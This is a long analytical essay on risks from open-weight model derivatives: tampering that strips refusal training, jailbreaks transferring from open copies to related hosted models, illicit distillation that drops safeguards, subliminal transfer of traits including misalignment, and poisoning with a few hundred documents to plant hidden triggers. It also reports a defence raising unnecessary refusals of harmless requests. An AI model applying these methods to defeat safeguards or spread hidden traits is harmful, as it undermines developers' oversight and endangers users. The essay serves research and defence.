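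This is much better evidence than a count of how often the published model refuses, but it has limits. OpenAI was testing a product that it wanted to release. Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and they didn't restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out, as a determined attacker might. On the other hand, they gave the rival open models no comparable training, so gpt-oss may have added less risk than the comparison suggests. The results date from August 2025, so they can't show that a more capable open model released in late 2026 would stay below the same level.

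### What would settle the question

Hossain and colleagues have largely established that refusal training does not survive determined tampering in today's open models. It is still uncertain whether filtering could protect a much more capable model. O'Brien and colleagues tested thorough filtering, but only against an attack that needed few resources. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with far more resources, but the model they tested had been only partially filtered.

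A decisive experiment would test thorough data filtering against a well-funded attack. A developer would train two nearly identical models of frontier ability, filtering the training data for only one. An independent team would then get both models' weights, web access, and perhaps $5 million for computing and $1 million for experts to prepare training data. The team would try to make each model as dangerous as possible while keeping at least 90% of its general ability. The tests would measure how much each model helped people with realistic but safe laboratory tasks, since multiple-choice questions reveal little about that.

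The team would also repeat the attack with smaller budgets, such as $1,000 and $100,000. If the unfiltered model became dangerous for $1,000, while the filtered one stayed safe after the team had spent the full $6 million, that would be strong evidence that the safeguard survives. If the filtered model instead became dangerous for $100,000, filtering would stop most individuals from making a dangerous version themselves, but they could still download one that a better-funded group had published.

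Even a safeguard that held at every budget would add little protection if attackers could get equally dangerous help from another open model. For hacking, the experiment would also need to test whether the filtered model could still find and repair flaws. If it couldn't, defenders would probably choose an unfiltered model, and attackers could download that one too.

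## Do weaknesses found in one version work against its relatives?

A downloaded model can also help someone attack a model they can't download. If a developer publishes a model's weights and also sells access to a hosted version, an attacker can practise on the download before trying to misuse the hosted version. This practice is more useful when the two models are more alike internally.

### Why related models respond alike

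A language model turns each prompt into long lists of numbers, which it recalculates at each layer. These lists are its internal representation of the prompt, and prompts that the model treats as similar get similar lists. Two questions about the maximum dose of paracetamol would probably get similar lists, while a question about a pharmacy's opening hours would get very different ones.

Refusals seem to depend on these representations. A model that has learned to decline certain requests will usually decline a new request that it represents similarly. Many jailbreaks plausibly work because unusual wording makes the model represent a harmful request as something else.

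Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights very little, so a fine-tuned model represents most prompts much as its parent does. Wording that misleads one may well mislead the other. Models that different companies trained separately are less likely to match this closely, although they may still resemble each other because they learned from much of the same public text.

Testing an open copy therefore reveals something about how the weights of a related hosted model will respond, but nothing about a filter that exists only on the provider's computers.

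### How far weaknesses carry over

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) compared 20 open-weight models and found that the more alike two models' representations were, the better a jailbreak's success on one predicted its success on the other. Direct descendants seem particularly exposed, since *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that jailbreaks developed on a base model worked better against its fine-tunes than jailbreaks developed on unrelated models did. In the main comparison in *JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), jailbreaks developed on an open Qwen model succeeded least often against the three closed systems, but the paper did not isolate the cause.

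These results are weak evidence about the newest models. The 20 open-weight models belong to families from 2024, and most have fewer than 10 billion parameters. The three closed systems date from 2025, but none is related to Qwen, so their resistance doesn't show that a hosted model would resist jailbreaks developed on an open model from the same family. Tan and colleagues tested related models, but these were fine-tunes of open models, not a commercial service with a provider's filters.

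Similarity may also be a poor guide to shared weaknesses outside a family. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) measured similarity in four ways. Within families, more similar pairs shared more weaknesses on every measure, with rank correlations from 0.57 to 0.91, where 1 means identical rankings. Between families, more similar pairs shared fewer weaknesses, with correlations from −0.30 to −0.69. Angell and colleagues analysed both kinds of pair together, so their result may partly reflect that the most similar models tend to belong to the same family. The result within families is the more worrying of the two, and it is the one that matters for a regulated service with open siblings.

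### Flaws in files

A model's file can have a flaw unrelated to what the model says. For example, the file of the small classifier that Nguyen and colleagues traced can run hidden code, however well the classifier judges text. A developer can remove this flaw without further training by saving the weights in a safer format, but that would not remove a model's vulnerability to certain wording.

People had downloaded the classifier's 24 fine-tunes nearly 12,000 times in total. Some of the 82 public applications that referred to the classifier loaded it directly. Five code repositories also published container images that included it. A container image packages a program with everything it needs to run, so a company could install one without knowing the classifier was inside.

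Nguyen and colleagues found the same channels across the full set of 16,977 flagged models. Public code referred to 3,757 of them, and references also appeared in 1,239 hosted applications and in repositories that produced 185 software packages. None of the recurring patterns they found in how programmers used these models included a check of where a model came from or whether it was safe to load. But a reference doesn't prove danger, since the model with the most references was a dummy that programmers use mainly for automated tests. The totals also include some models with hidden structures that change their answers when a particular trigger appears, which is closer to a flaw in behaviour.

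A provider can fairly easily protect its hosted service from unsafe files, because a flaw in a file spreads only when someone copies or loads it. A flaw in the file for the pharmacy chain's assistant can't reach the developer's service unless the developer loads that file. Weaknesses in behaviour are harder to keep out, because both models may already have inherited the same one from their common ancestor.

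### When backups fail together

An inherited weakness also makes it more likely that several services will fail at once. Suppose ten hospitals each use an assistant from a different company, and each assistant has a 2% chance of failing severely in any year. If the causes are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is

0.02¹⁰ ≈ 1 × 10⁻¹⁷,

which is negligible. Now suppose that all ten companies built on the same base model, and that half of each assistant's risk comes from a single flaw in it. There is a 1% chance each year that someone exploits the flaw, and if that happens every assistant fails. The other half of the risk is still independent, so the chance that all ten fail is

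0.01 + (0.99 × 0.01¹⁰) ≈ 0.01, or about 1%.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure. All ten assistants are now about a thousand trillion times more likely to fail together, although each is as reliable as before. The chance that at least one fails in a given year has dropped from about 18% to about 11%, because failures now tend to happen together. A regulator who counted only the years with a failure might conclude that things had improved.

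Even a small shared risk makes it much more likely that all the assistants fail together. If the common flaw accounted for only a hundredth of each assistant's risk, the chance of all ten failing would be about one in 5,000, compared with 10⁻¹⁷ if their failures were independent. A hospital that keeps a derivative as a backup for the hosted model it came from may therefore have much less protection than it thinks.

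Avoiding models with shared weights might not be enough to avoid shared weaknesses. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues found that groups of six to ten models shared more weaknesses after training on the outputs of one teacher model (*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, 2026).

### Evidence from shared mistakes

There is little direct evidence about how often real AI services fail together, but several researchers have measured whether models make the same mistakes on tests. These tests measure wrong answers rather than safeguard failures, so the results show only how independent the models are in general.

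Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, they agreed about 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so choosing among them at random would have produced agreement a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more answers to choose from, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

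Common origins explain part of this. On the larger leaderboard, models from the same company agreed about 7 percentage points more often than others, and models with the same architecture about 8 points more, after allowing for other differences. One of Meta's image-reading models gave the same wrong answer as a related text model 97% of the time. But a Google model and one from the company Writer agreed more than 99% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their developers and architectures differed. A hospital that chose the two most accurate models might therefore get less variety than one that chose two less accurate ones.

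Some of this agreement may arise because a question has one very tempting wrong answer, which many models will choose even if they have little else in common. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that the amount of excess agreement depends on how one expects independent models to behave, and on which models and questions one includes. That makes it hard to interpret the correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 that *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. When something unlikely happens, all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction, and some of the answers had probably leaked into the models' training data.

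Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, accounted for tempting wrong answers by checking how often other models gave the same wrong answer to each question. They tested 38 models on ten sets of questions and separately measured how differently the models wrote. They measured this with file compression, since texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared errors scored 0.167 for the pairs of models that wrote most alike and 0.086 for the pairs that wrote least alike. Choosing models that write differently might therefore remove about half of the agreement beyond chance. The link between writing and shared errors was modest, and clear on only four of the ten sets taken separately.

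Shared errors also make taking a vote among several models less useful. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, who had twelve models write programs to solve 224 problems. Combining five programs by majority vote produced less than half the improvement that would have been expected if the programs had failed independently. For example, if each program failed 10% of the time, a majority of five independent programs would fail about 0.9% of the time. With less than half that improvement, the failure rate would stay above 5%.

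### Fixes that reach only some versions

Tse and colleagues point out that a correction to an open model, unlike one to a hosted model, helps only if downstream developers choose to adopt it. Adopting it can take a lot of work. If the developer publishes corrected weights, they won't include the pharmacy chain's changes, so the chain has to repeat its fine-tuning and tests. If the chain used an adapter instead, the adapter may not work properly with the new weights. Anyone who had merged the chain's model with another would then have to redo the merge. And if the developer corrected its hosted service by changing a filter, there may be no new weights to download.

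Many derivatives would probably keep the weakness for a long time. If a base model has 1,000 of them, and each month 10% of those still uncorrected receive the fix, then after six months

1,000 × 0.9⁶ ≈ 531

are still uncorrected. This is an invented rate, and the real one could be much lower, since many people publish a model and never return to it. Most of the flagged classifier's fine-tunes had not even moved to a safer file format, which is far easier than repeating the fine-tuning.

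Fixing the hosted model may even put the remaining derivatives in more danger. Attackers often compare a program before and after a security update to work out what the update repaired. People with a downloaded model could similarly learn about a weakness from the provider's announcement, or by noticing which requests the hosted version has started to refuse. They may still be able to exploit that weakness in their own copy and everyone else's. It isn't clear how often this happens with language models.

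Anthropic could describe its repair of Fable 5 without worrying about downloaded copies of Fable, since it had not published the weights. A developer that has published a related model's weights has a harder time deciding when to announce a repair. It could privately warn the makers of the most popular derivatives and delay its announcement until they have had time to update. But it can't warn anonymous makers, and if it also delays fixing its hosted service, it leaves its own customers exposed.

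### Making siblings less alike

A developer could instead try to make its hosted model respond differently from its open relatives. Wertheizer and colleagues developed a defence, AnchorRep, that does this with a small adapter. Training pushes the model's representations of harmful prompts away from those of a second model, called the anchor, and towards refusal. It also keeps the model's responses to harmless prompts close to the originals. Training took 15 to 30 minutes on a single processor and needed no examples of jailbreaks.

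The defence was tested on five models, using jailbreaks developed on 20 open ones. The jailbreaks' success rate against Mistral-7B fell from 36% to 1.1%, and the other four defended models did at least as well.

The main drawback was unnecessary refusals. On a test of harmless requests that sound suspicious, the defended models refused up to 7.7 percentage points more often than before, and on another test one model refused 12.8 points more often. Other defences had worse side effects. One turned 77% of Llama-3's answers to harmless requests into gibberish, and another raised Mistral's unnecessary refusals by nearly 18 points.

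AnchorRep would probably not work as well for a regulated frontier model. The five models tested are old and have only 7 to 14 billion parameters. An anchor from the model's own family also reduced jailbreaks less than one from a different family, which is discouraging for a provider mainly worried about an open sibling. The defended models resisted only some of the attacks developed directly on them, so the method would suit a hosted model better than a published one.

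Similarity also makes repairs and testing more useful across versions. Han and Takahashi's add-on, made from one original model, improved the safety of that model's fine-tunes because they still represented prompts in much the same way. If a developer made its hosted model very different from the published one, a repair for one might not work on the other, and testing one would reveal less about the other. Training a separate model for the hosted service would be very expensive, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that two accurate models would still share many errors.

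### Testing a regulated model against its real derivatives

The best test would use a current regulated model that its provider both publishes and hosts. An independent team would choose 50 popular derivatives, including fine-tunes, merges and models trained on its outputs, and 50 unrelated models of similar ability. It would collect 20 weaknesses from each, which makes 1,000 from each group, and try them all on the hosted model under secure conditions. It would do this once with the provider's filters off and once with them on. The results might look like this:

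| Share of weaknesses that worked on the hosted model (invented figures) | Filters off | Filters on |
|---|---|---|
| Found in its derivatives | 40% | 2% |
| Found in unrelated models | 15% | 1% |

Weaknesses from derivatives work far more often than the others when the filters are off, so common ancestry matters a great deal. With the filters on, hardly any from either group work, so the provider could publish the weights and still protect its service fairly well, as long as none of the few successes was catastrophic. If 30% of the weaknesses from derivatives still worked with the filters on, the published copy would seriously endanger the hosted service, and the provider would have good reason to host a different model from the one it publishes.

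The provider would then fix the weaknesses the test had found, and the team would repeat the test three months later on the hosted model and the latest versions of the 50 derivatives. The second test would show whether the fix held, how many makers had adopted it, and whether some derivatives had become easier to misuse since the provider announced it.

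## Can behaviour and capabilities pass through training data?

Two models that share no weights can still become alike if one trains on text the other wrote. A competitor may train its model on a regulated model's answers, or the regulated model's developer may train on a derivative's output. Most evidence about competitors comes from the companies that accuse them. The evidence about traits passing from a derivative back to the regulated model comes from laboratory experiments, many of which tested a model's preference for a particular animal.

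### The accusations of February 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training their models on Claude's answers without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000, less than 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and says the companies reached it through relay services.

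The average account made roughly 700 requests, which might not look unusual for a business customer. Anthropic therefore looked for patterns across accounts, such as huge numbers of similar requests aimed at the same few abilities. The companies mainly targeted programming, using software tools and reasoning through long tasks. DeepSeek allegedly also had Claude grade answers. A developer can use such grades in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training reinforces the behaviour that earned high grades. The model then benefits from Claude's judgement without copying its sentences.

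If each exchange contained 1,000 tokens (an invented figure), the total would be

16,000,000 × 1,000 = 1.6 × 10¹⁰ tokens.

That is about a thousandth of the 15 trillion tokens in the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model. It is far too little to train a large model from scratch, but 1,600 times as much as the pharmacy chain used to fine-tune its assistant.

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, other companies' observations. It matched some of Moonshot's traffic to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign in progress, and when it released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. These details are specific enough to make the accusation credible, but Anthropic described the evidence without publishing the records. Even the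 records would show only who collected the answers, not how much the answers improved anyone's model, so they wouldn't establish Anthropic's further claim that the companies' rapid progress depends significantly on American models. Anthropic uses that claim to argue for export controls on chips, which it has long supported.

*Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reports that CNN asked all three companies for comment, but includes no replies. DeepSeek had also not publicly answered a similar accusation that OpenAI made earlier that month. Some critics attacked Anthropic's right to complain. Financial Express' *'Anthropic has to pay Billions for Theft'* quotes Elon Musk accusing Anthropic of itself stealing training data. Fortune (2026) notes that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. Anthropic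 may well be hypocritical, but that doesn't affect whether the three companies copied Claude.

In a separate accusation in July, the Trump administration claimed that Moonshot had illegally used Anthropic's technology to build its flagship model. China rejected the claim and insisted that its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Researchers raised more technical doubts. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reports that they pointed to a lack of evidence, and that some drew attention to the model's own technical innovations. A model can contain real innovations and still be partly the product of distillation, but the government had the burden of proof.

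In September Anthropic separately claimed that Chinese labs had passed their customers' questions to Claude and presented the answers as their own (Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026)). A company could do this without training anything, so heavy traffic from a competitor isn't always a sign of distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published the same month, mentions one illicit distillation case that involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class. Anthropic says it disrupted the operation, but the operation had evidently gained access to one of its strongest models.

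### Why safeguards may not come with the abilities

A company that distils a model chooses which questions to ask it and which answers to train on. Suppose the company collects a million of Claude's answers to programming questions, and 500 of them are refusals. It will probably delete the refusals because they contain no programming, so its own model will get 999,500 examples of skilled help and none of declining to help. The answers also don't contain the filters and monitoring around Claude, so a model trained on them can't learn those safeguards directly.

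Distillation may also weaken safeguards that the student already had. Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on harmless examples can damage refusal training, so training on a million helpful answers about programming could have the same effect. However, the company can repair the damage with its own safety training, or include Claude's refusals in the training data.

Anthropic says that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to retain its safeguards, but gives no measurements to support this. Tech Against Terrorism found that unaltered open-weight models refused to help terrorists about as reliably as closed ones. This is some reason to doubt that open models generally lack safeguards, but outsiders don't know which of them relied heavily on distillation.

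Someone with access to the student before and after distillation could measure the effect fairly easily. Suppose Claude refuses 95% of a set of dangerous requests. If the student refuses 90% before distillation and 40% afterwards, distillation has removed most of the student's own safeguards. If the student refuses 40% both times, it has failed to acquire Claude's. They would also have to test whether the student had become better at dangerous tasks, because a model that refuses less but can't help with those tasks adds little risk. The accused companies are best placed to run these tests and have little reason to publish the results.

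### The American government's response

On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, to the heads of government departments. The office's director, Michael Kratsios, wrote that foreign entities "principally based in China" were running industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models. Asia Times quotes him as alleging that they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts, and jailbreaks to expose proprietary information. The Next Web reported that the government would share intelligence about the campaigns with American AI companies and explore ways to hold the perpetrators accountable.

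Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports Kratsios's view that distillers cannot replicate the full capabilities of American models. According to ASIS International, he expected the copies to appear comparable on selected tests at a fraction of the cost. He also wrote that distillation lets foreign companies "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models. If he is right, a buyer who relied on test scores would overestimate a copy's abilities and might not notice its missing safeguards.

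Congress was considering stronger measures. The day before the memorandum, a House committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would require assessments of distillation attacks, create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). The think tank IAPS welcomed the government's first steps, but argued in *AI Distillation Attacks* that the memorandum needed specific accountability mechanisms and a link to policy on advanced chips. A further directive in June required senior officials, including the defence secretary, to work with companies on protecting models from theft and copying (Government Executive, 2026).

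Shared intelligence could help a provider recognise a campaign already seen on a competitor's service, and sanctions might discourage a large company from starting one. Neither would affect a distilled model whose weights are already public.

Providers can also try to make their answers less useful for training other models. Anthropic says it is developing such countermeasures and wants to avoid making Claude worse for legitimate customers. That will be difficult when customers and distillers want the same kind of answer. For example, a step-by-step explanation of why two drugs interact helps a trainee pharmacist, but it is also useful to a distiller as training data.

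### Learning a trait from unrelated data

A regulated model's developer can search a derivative's training data for dangerous answers and remove them. But in 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire another model's traits from data with no apparent connection to those traits, an effect they called subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and fine-tune a student model on the rest, without telling it about cats. When they then ask the student for its favourite animal, it may answer cats.

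Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, it appeared only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises two of Cloud and colleagues' checks, which suggest that the numbers weren't just a code for "cat". The trait did not pass between models that started training from different random weights, although either model should have been able to read a code. Transfer in GPT-4.1 nano also dropped sharply when the researchers shuffled the numbers across the teacher's replies, which kept every number but destroyed the sequences.

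A love of cats is harmless, but *Subliminal Learning Across Models* mentions that the same team also transferred misalignment. Suppose the pharmacy chain's assistant has become reckless, and the developer of its base model uses it to write arithmetic exercises for training the next model. None of the exercises mentions a medicine, so a filter for dangerous medical advice passes them all. If subliminal learning works in this setting, the next model could still become more reckless about doses.

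One possible explanation for subliminal learning is that a model stores more concepts than it has separate places for, so unrelated concepts overlap. Training that strengthens certain numbers may then also strengthen a liking for cats. *Subliminal Learning as a Byproduct of Superposition* (2025) tested this in two toy models and found that suppressing the overlap also suppressed subliminal learning. Real language models are much more complicated, so this result is only suggestive.

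### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues also proved that when a teacher and a student start with the same weights, training the student on the teacher's outputs will, under certain conditions, move the student's weights in a direction aligned with the teacher's own change. This holds whatever the outputs are about.

Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights, and let L(θ) be a score that falls as a model shows the trait more strongly. The teacher takes one small training step towards the trait:

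Δ = −ε∇L(θ₀)

Here ∇L is the direction in which the score rises fastest, and ε is a small positive number. The student starts at θ₀ and trains to match the teacher's outputs on unrelated prompts, such as lists of numbers. Because the teacher has moved only slightly, its outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. A small step to reduce the squared difference moves the student's weights by

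s = ηJᵀJΔ,

where η is the size of the step and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. To see whether the student has moved the same way as the teacher, multiply the two changes together:

s · Δ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. To a first approximation, its trait score changes by

∇L(θ₀) · s = −(η/ε)‖JΔ‖² ≤ 0,

which means that the trait gets stronger or stays the same. If the teacher's change affects the number lists at all, the student acquires a little of the trait from them. The prompts need have nothing to do with cats.

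If the student starts from different weights, most of the difference between its outputs and the teacher's is unrelated to the trait. Training may then move the student's weights in almost any direction, so the proof no longer guarantees transfer, though transfer is still possible. The proof also assumes small training steps and direct access to the teacher's outputs, whereas the student in the number experiments is trained only on samples of text.

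### Is it an artefact of adapters?

In June 2026 Nief and colleagues argued that subliminal learning was a side effect of a particular training method. Their students learned through low-rank adapters, known as LoRA, which add the product of two thin tables, B and A, to the original table of weights W₀:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

The rank, r, is the width of the thin tables, and α controls the strength of the change. A square table with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-8 adapter for it has 65,536. A low rank therefore limits how the student can imitate the teacher's numbers.

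Nief and colleagues used 10,000 examples for each teacher. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B named the wolf in 8.9% of answers. After training on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers, the rate was 1.0% with a rank-2 adapter, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. The effect disappeared under full fine-tuning. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. When the student trained with Qwen's usual prompt but answered without one, the 50.4% fell to 12.9%. Replacing the name "Qwen" with "Claude" throughout raised the highest rate to 75.8%. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning was too fragile to pass on behaviour reliably.

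Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, used the same Qwen model to challenge the conclusion about adapters. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for every rank. Feng chose the best rate for each rank and discarded any model that had become incoherent. Models trained with low-rank adapters then acquired the trait from 10,000 examples. Those trained with high-rank adapters or full fine-tuning also acquired it, but needed much more data, up to a million examples. Training on the same 10,000 examples 40 times worked less well than training on 25,800 different ones twice.

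This reply is persuasive and makes the effect more relevant to large developers, who have plenty of data and often train all the weights. It doesn't address the effect's dependence on system prompts, which Feng did not set out to test.

### Does it need a shared starting point?

In October, Tang and colleagues went further, finding transfer under full fine-tuning with a simple training method, and between models that shared neither starting weights nor training data. Most of their detailed experiments used Pythia-160M, a very small model whose developers published many versions for research. Two versions meant to have different starting weights turned out not to, so the researchers trained replacements.

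A student counted as a success only if it favoured the teacher's animal more than every comparable control did, each trained on numbers from a teacher without that preference. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of students passed, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and saw their training text in a different order, 19% passed, with a median gain of only 0.8 points. The largest gain in that group was 61.1 points, so a small median gain doesn't rule out an occasional large one. When one model was Pythia and the other was OLMo, which has a different architecture, 14% passed, with a median gain of 2.5 points.

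These were far more successes than chance would produce, so transfer does not require shared starting weights, at least in small models. Sharing them still made a large difference in Pythia but mattered less in OLMo, where students that shared only their training data with the teacher did slightly better than students that shared only starting weights. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's language. A commercial developer would probably notice the damage and reject the model.

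The results changed when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text. In this method, the student writes text and receives the probability the teacher would have given each possible next token, which is much more information than a finished sentence provides. The preference passed in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, some with billions of parameters. In 13 of the 30, it passed more strongly from a teacher built on a different model than from one built on the student's own base model. In related experiments, much of the effect came from the probabilities of the animals' names, which the student received even though the text never mentioned an animal.

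Text copied from the web doesn't include these probabilities, so this result provides little evidence about accidental contamination. It matters more to a developer that downloads a derivative and uses it directly as a teacher, since anyone with the weights can calculate the probabilities.

### Traits that turn into other traits

Also in October, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) tested what else a student learns besides the teacher's trait. The study used five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and each student had the same base model as its teacher. For example, a student trained on data from a teacher that liked the colour emerald might become fonder of green. In 678 of 900 comparisons, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. In 508 of those, the other trait belonged to the same group as the teacher's, such as shades of one colour or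 cities in one region.

The gains were relative, so students may still have rarely given the new answer. An answer whose probability rises from 0.01% to 0.1% has become ten times as likely but is still rare. This may explain why Zhao and Zhong found a pattern of transfer in Llama 3.1, while Nief and colleagues, who counted actual answers, found none. Similarly, Feng saw the probability of "cat" rise steadily for a thousand steps of a single training run before the model began to output it.

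The four sets of experiments measured different things, so their figures are not directly comparable.

| | Models | Training | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nief and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, same base | Adapters and full fine-tuning, 10,000 examples | Wolf rises from 8.9% to 50.4% at best rank shown here with the usual prompt; no effect with full fine-tuning |
| Feng | Qwen2.5-7B, same base | Adapters and full fine-tuning, up to 1 million examples | Transfer at every rank and with full fine-tuning |
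| Tang and colleagues | Mostly Pythia-160M, same and different bases | Number lists or the teacher's probabilities | With number lists, median gain among successes of 35.3 points for the same model and 0.8 for different starts and data order |
| Zhao and Zhong | Five models of 7–8 billion parameters, same base | Rank-8 adapters, usually 10,000 examples | Another trait gains more than the teacher's in 678 of 900 cases |

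Subliminal learning is therefore not just an artefact of adapters, but it is unpredictable. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* notes that almost any detail of an experiment can remove the effect, and that nobody can yet reliably predict which traits a given training process will pass on. As a result, a regulated provider can neither assume the effect is absent nor test for every trait that might appear.

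### The way back to the regulated model

The danger to a hosted model depends on how the derivative's outputs reach it. The situation closest to the experiments would be a developer using a derivative of its current model to write training examples for an update of that same model. A developer might do this because a derivative that specialises in medicine, for example, may write better medical examples than its parent. Teacher and student would then share a base, and thousands of examples would come from one teacher. If the developer trained its next model from new random weights, the theorem would no longer apply, although Tang and colleagues' results suggest some risk would remain.

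The public web is a much less direct route. Suppose the developer trains on a collection of 15 trillion tokens that includes 100,000 of the pharmacy assistant's answers, each 200 tokens long:

(100,000 × 200) ÷ (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 0.0000013

The assistant has written little more than a millionth of the text. Nief et al. and Feng each trained their student models entirely on one teacher's data, so their results give little reason to expect a subliminal effect when the assistant's share is this small. The developer should worry more about the visible content of the answers. If hardly anyone else has written about a new drug, a few hundred wrong answers could be most of what the model learns about it.

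However, even a small share of the training data can do harm if someone chose the documents deliberately. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) found that about 250 malicious documents could plant a hidden trigger in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number barely changed with model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. If each document had 1,000 tokens and the model trained on 260 billion, the malicious documents would again be about a millionth of the total.

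The trigger in the main experiments made the model produce gibberish, which is much less dangerous than a hidden tendency to give harmful help. The poisoned documents also all taught the same unusual association, which no other text contradicted. A pharmacy assistant's scattered mistakes would be contradicted by thousands of correct pages about the same drugs. Souly and colleagues' result is therefore better evidence about sabotage than about accidents. A saboteur doesn't need a derivative, so a provider could cut every link with derivatives of its model and still have this problem.

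Deliberate poisoning could also use subtler material. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes ordinary-looking text that passed on admiration for Catholicism, New York City, Stalin and other subjects, even between model families. Tang and colleagues point out that ordinary text can carry more meaning than a list of numbers, so some of the transfer may come from faint but real associations rather than a purely hidden signal. This distinction matters less to a developer whose filter has missed the text than to researchers trying to explain the effect.

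### Keeping unwanted traits out

Filtering is still the obvious protection against visible errors. A developer can compare medical answers with a trusted reference, remove exact copies and reject pages from unreliable sites. But searching for the trait itself won't stop subliminal learning, since the data in those experiments had already passed such a search. According to Tang and colleagues, Draganov and colleagues also passed preferences between model families through filtered text, and reported that poisoning could survive defences that work on the data.

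A developer can also record which model wrote each training example, then exclude the outputs of any derivative that later turns out to be faulty. Suppose the records attribute 40,000 of its ten million examples to the pharmacy assistant. The developer can remove those, repeat the affected training and keep the other 99.6%. Without records, it may have to guess which examples to remove. Such records are practical for data that the developer generated itself, but web text is seldom labelled with the model that wrote it, though watermarks might identify some of it.

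Choosing a teacher from another model family should reduce the risk when the student learns from text. In Tang and colleagues' Pythia experiments, both the share of successful students and the typical gain were much lower when teacher and student had different origins. This advantage was inconsistent when students learned from the teacher's probabilities. An unrelated teacher may also bring traits of its own, and the developer probably knows less about how someone else trained it.

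The developer can test the teacher before using it, but this won't catch everything either. Tang and colleagues found that teachers with similar measured preferences could pass them on to very different degrees, depending on how the teachers' own training documents had expressed the preference. Examining the teacher's training data as well would be safer, but this is often impossible with an anonymous derivative.

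Tests of the student should cover related traits and the probabilities of bad answers, as well as the answers it happens to give. For example, if the assistant overpraises one painkiller, the student might come to favour a similar one. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* mentions an effective treatment by Kitkana and colleagues, but the treatment works only when the developer already knows which trait to remove.

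### A test in production training

Nobody has shown that a derivative's hidden trait reached a commercial model by accident. To find out whether it could, a developer would have to repeat the experiments inside its normal training process, using a harmless, easily recognised trait. The developer might give a derivative a slight preference for recommending tea, then have that derivative write 1% of the examples for an otherwise ordinary update. The usual filters would remove any mention of drinks. A control model would get the same number of examples from a derivative that was identical except that it lacked the preference.

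The developer would put both models through all its later safety training before comparing them. It would repeat the test with teachers from other model families, using either their text or their output probabilities, and with teacher data making up a smaller share of the training data. It should also test a more important trait, such as overconfidence, because a preference for tea may spread differently from a trait that affects many kinds of answer.

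The test would need a large number of questions. Suppose the control recommends tea in 0.1% of answers and the other model in 0.2%. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of answers needed from each model is roughly

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 0.001 and p₂ = 0.002, n is about 23,500. A test with 500 questions would almost certainly miss the difference. Yet if the trait were recommending dangerous doses, and the service answered a million medical questions a day, it would give 1,000 more dangerous answers every day.

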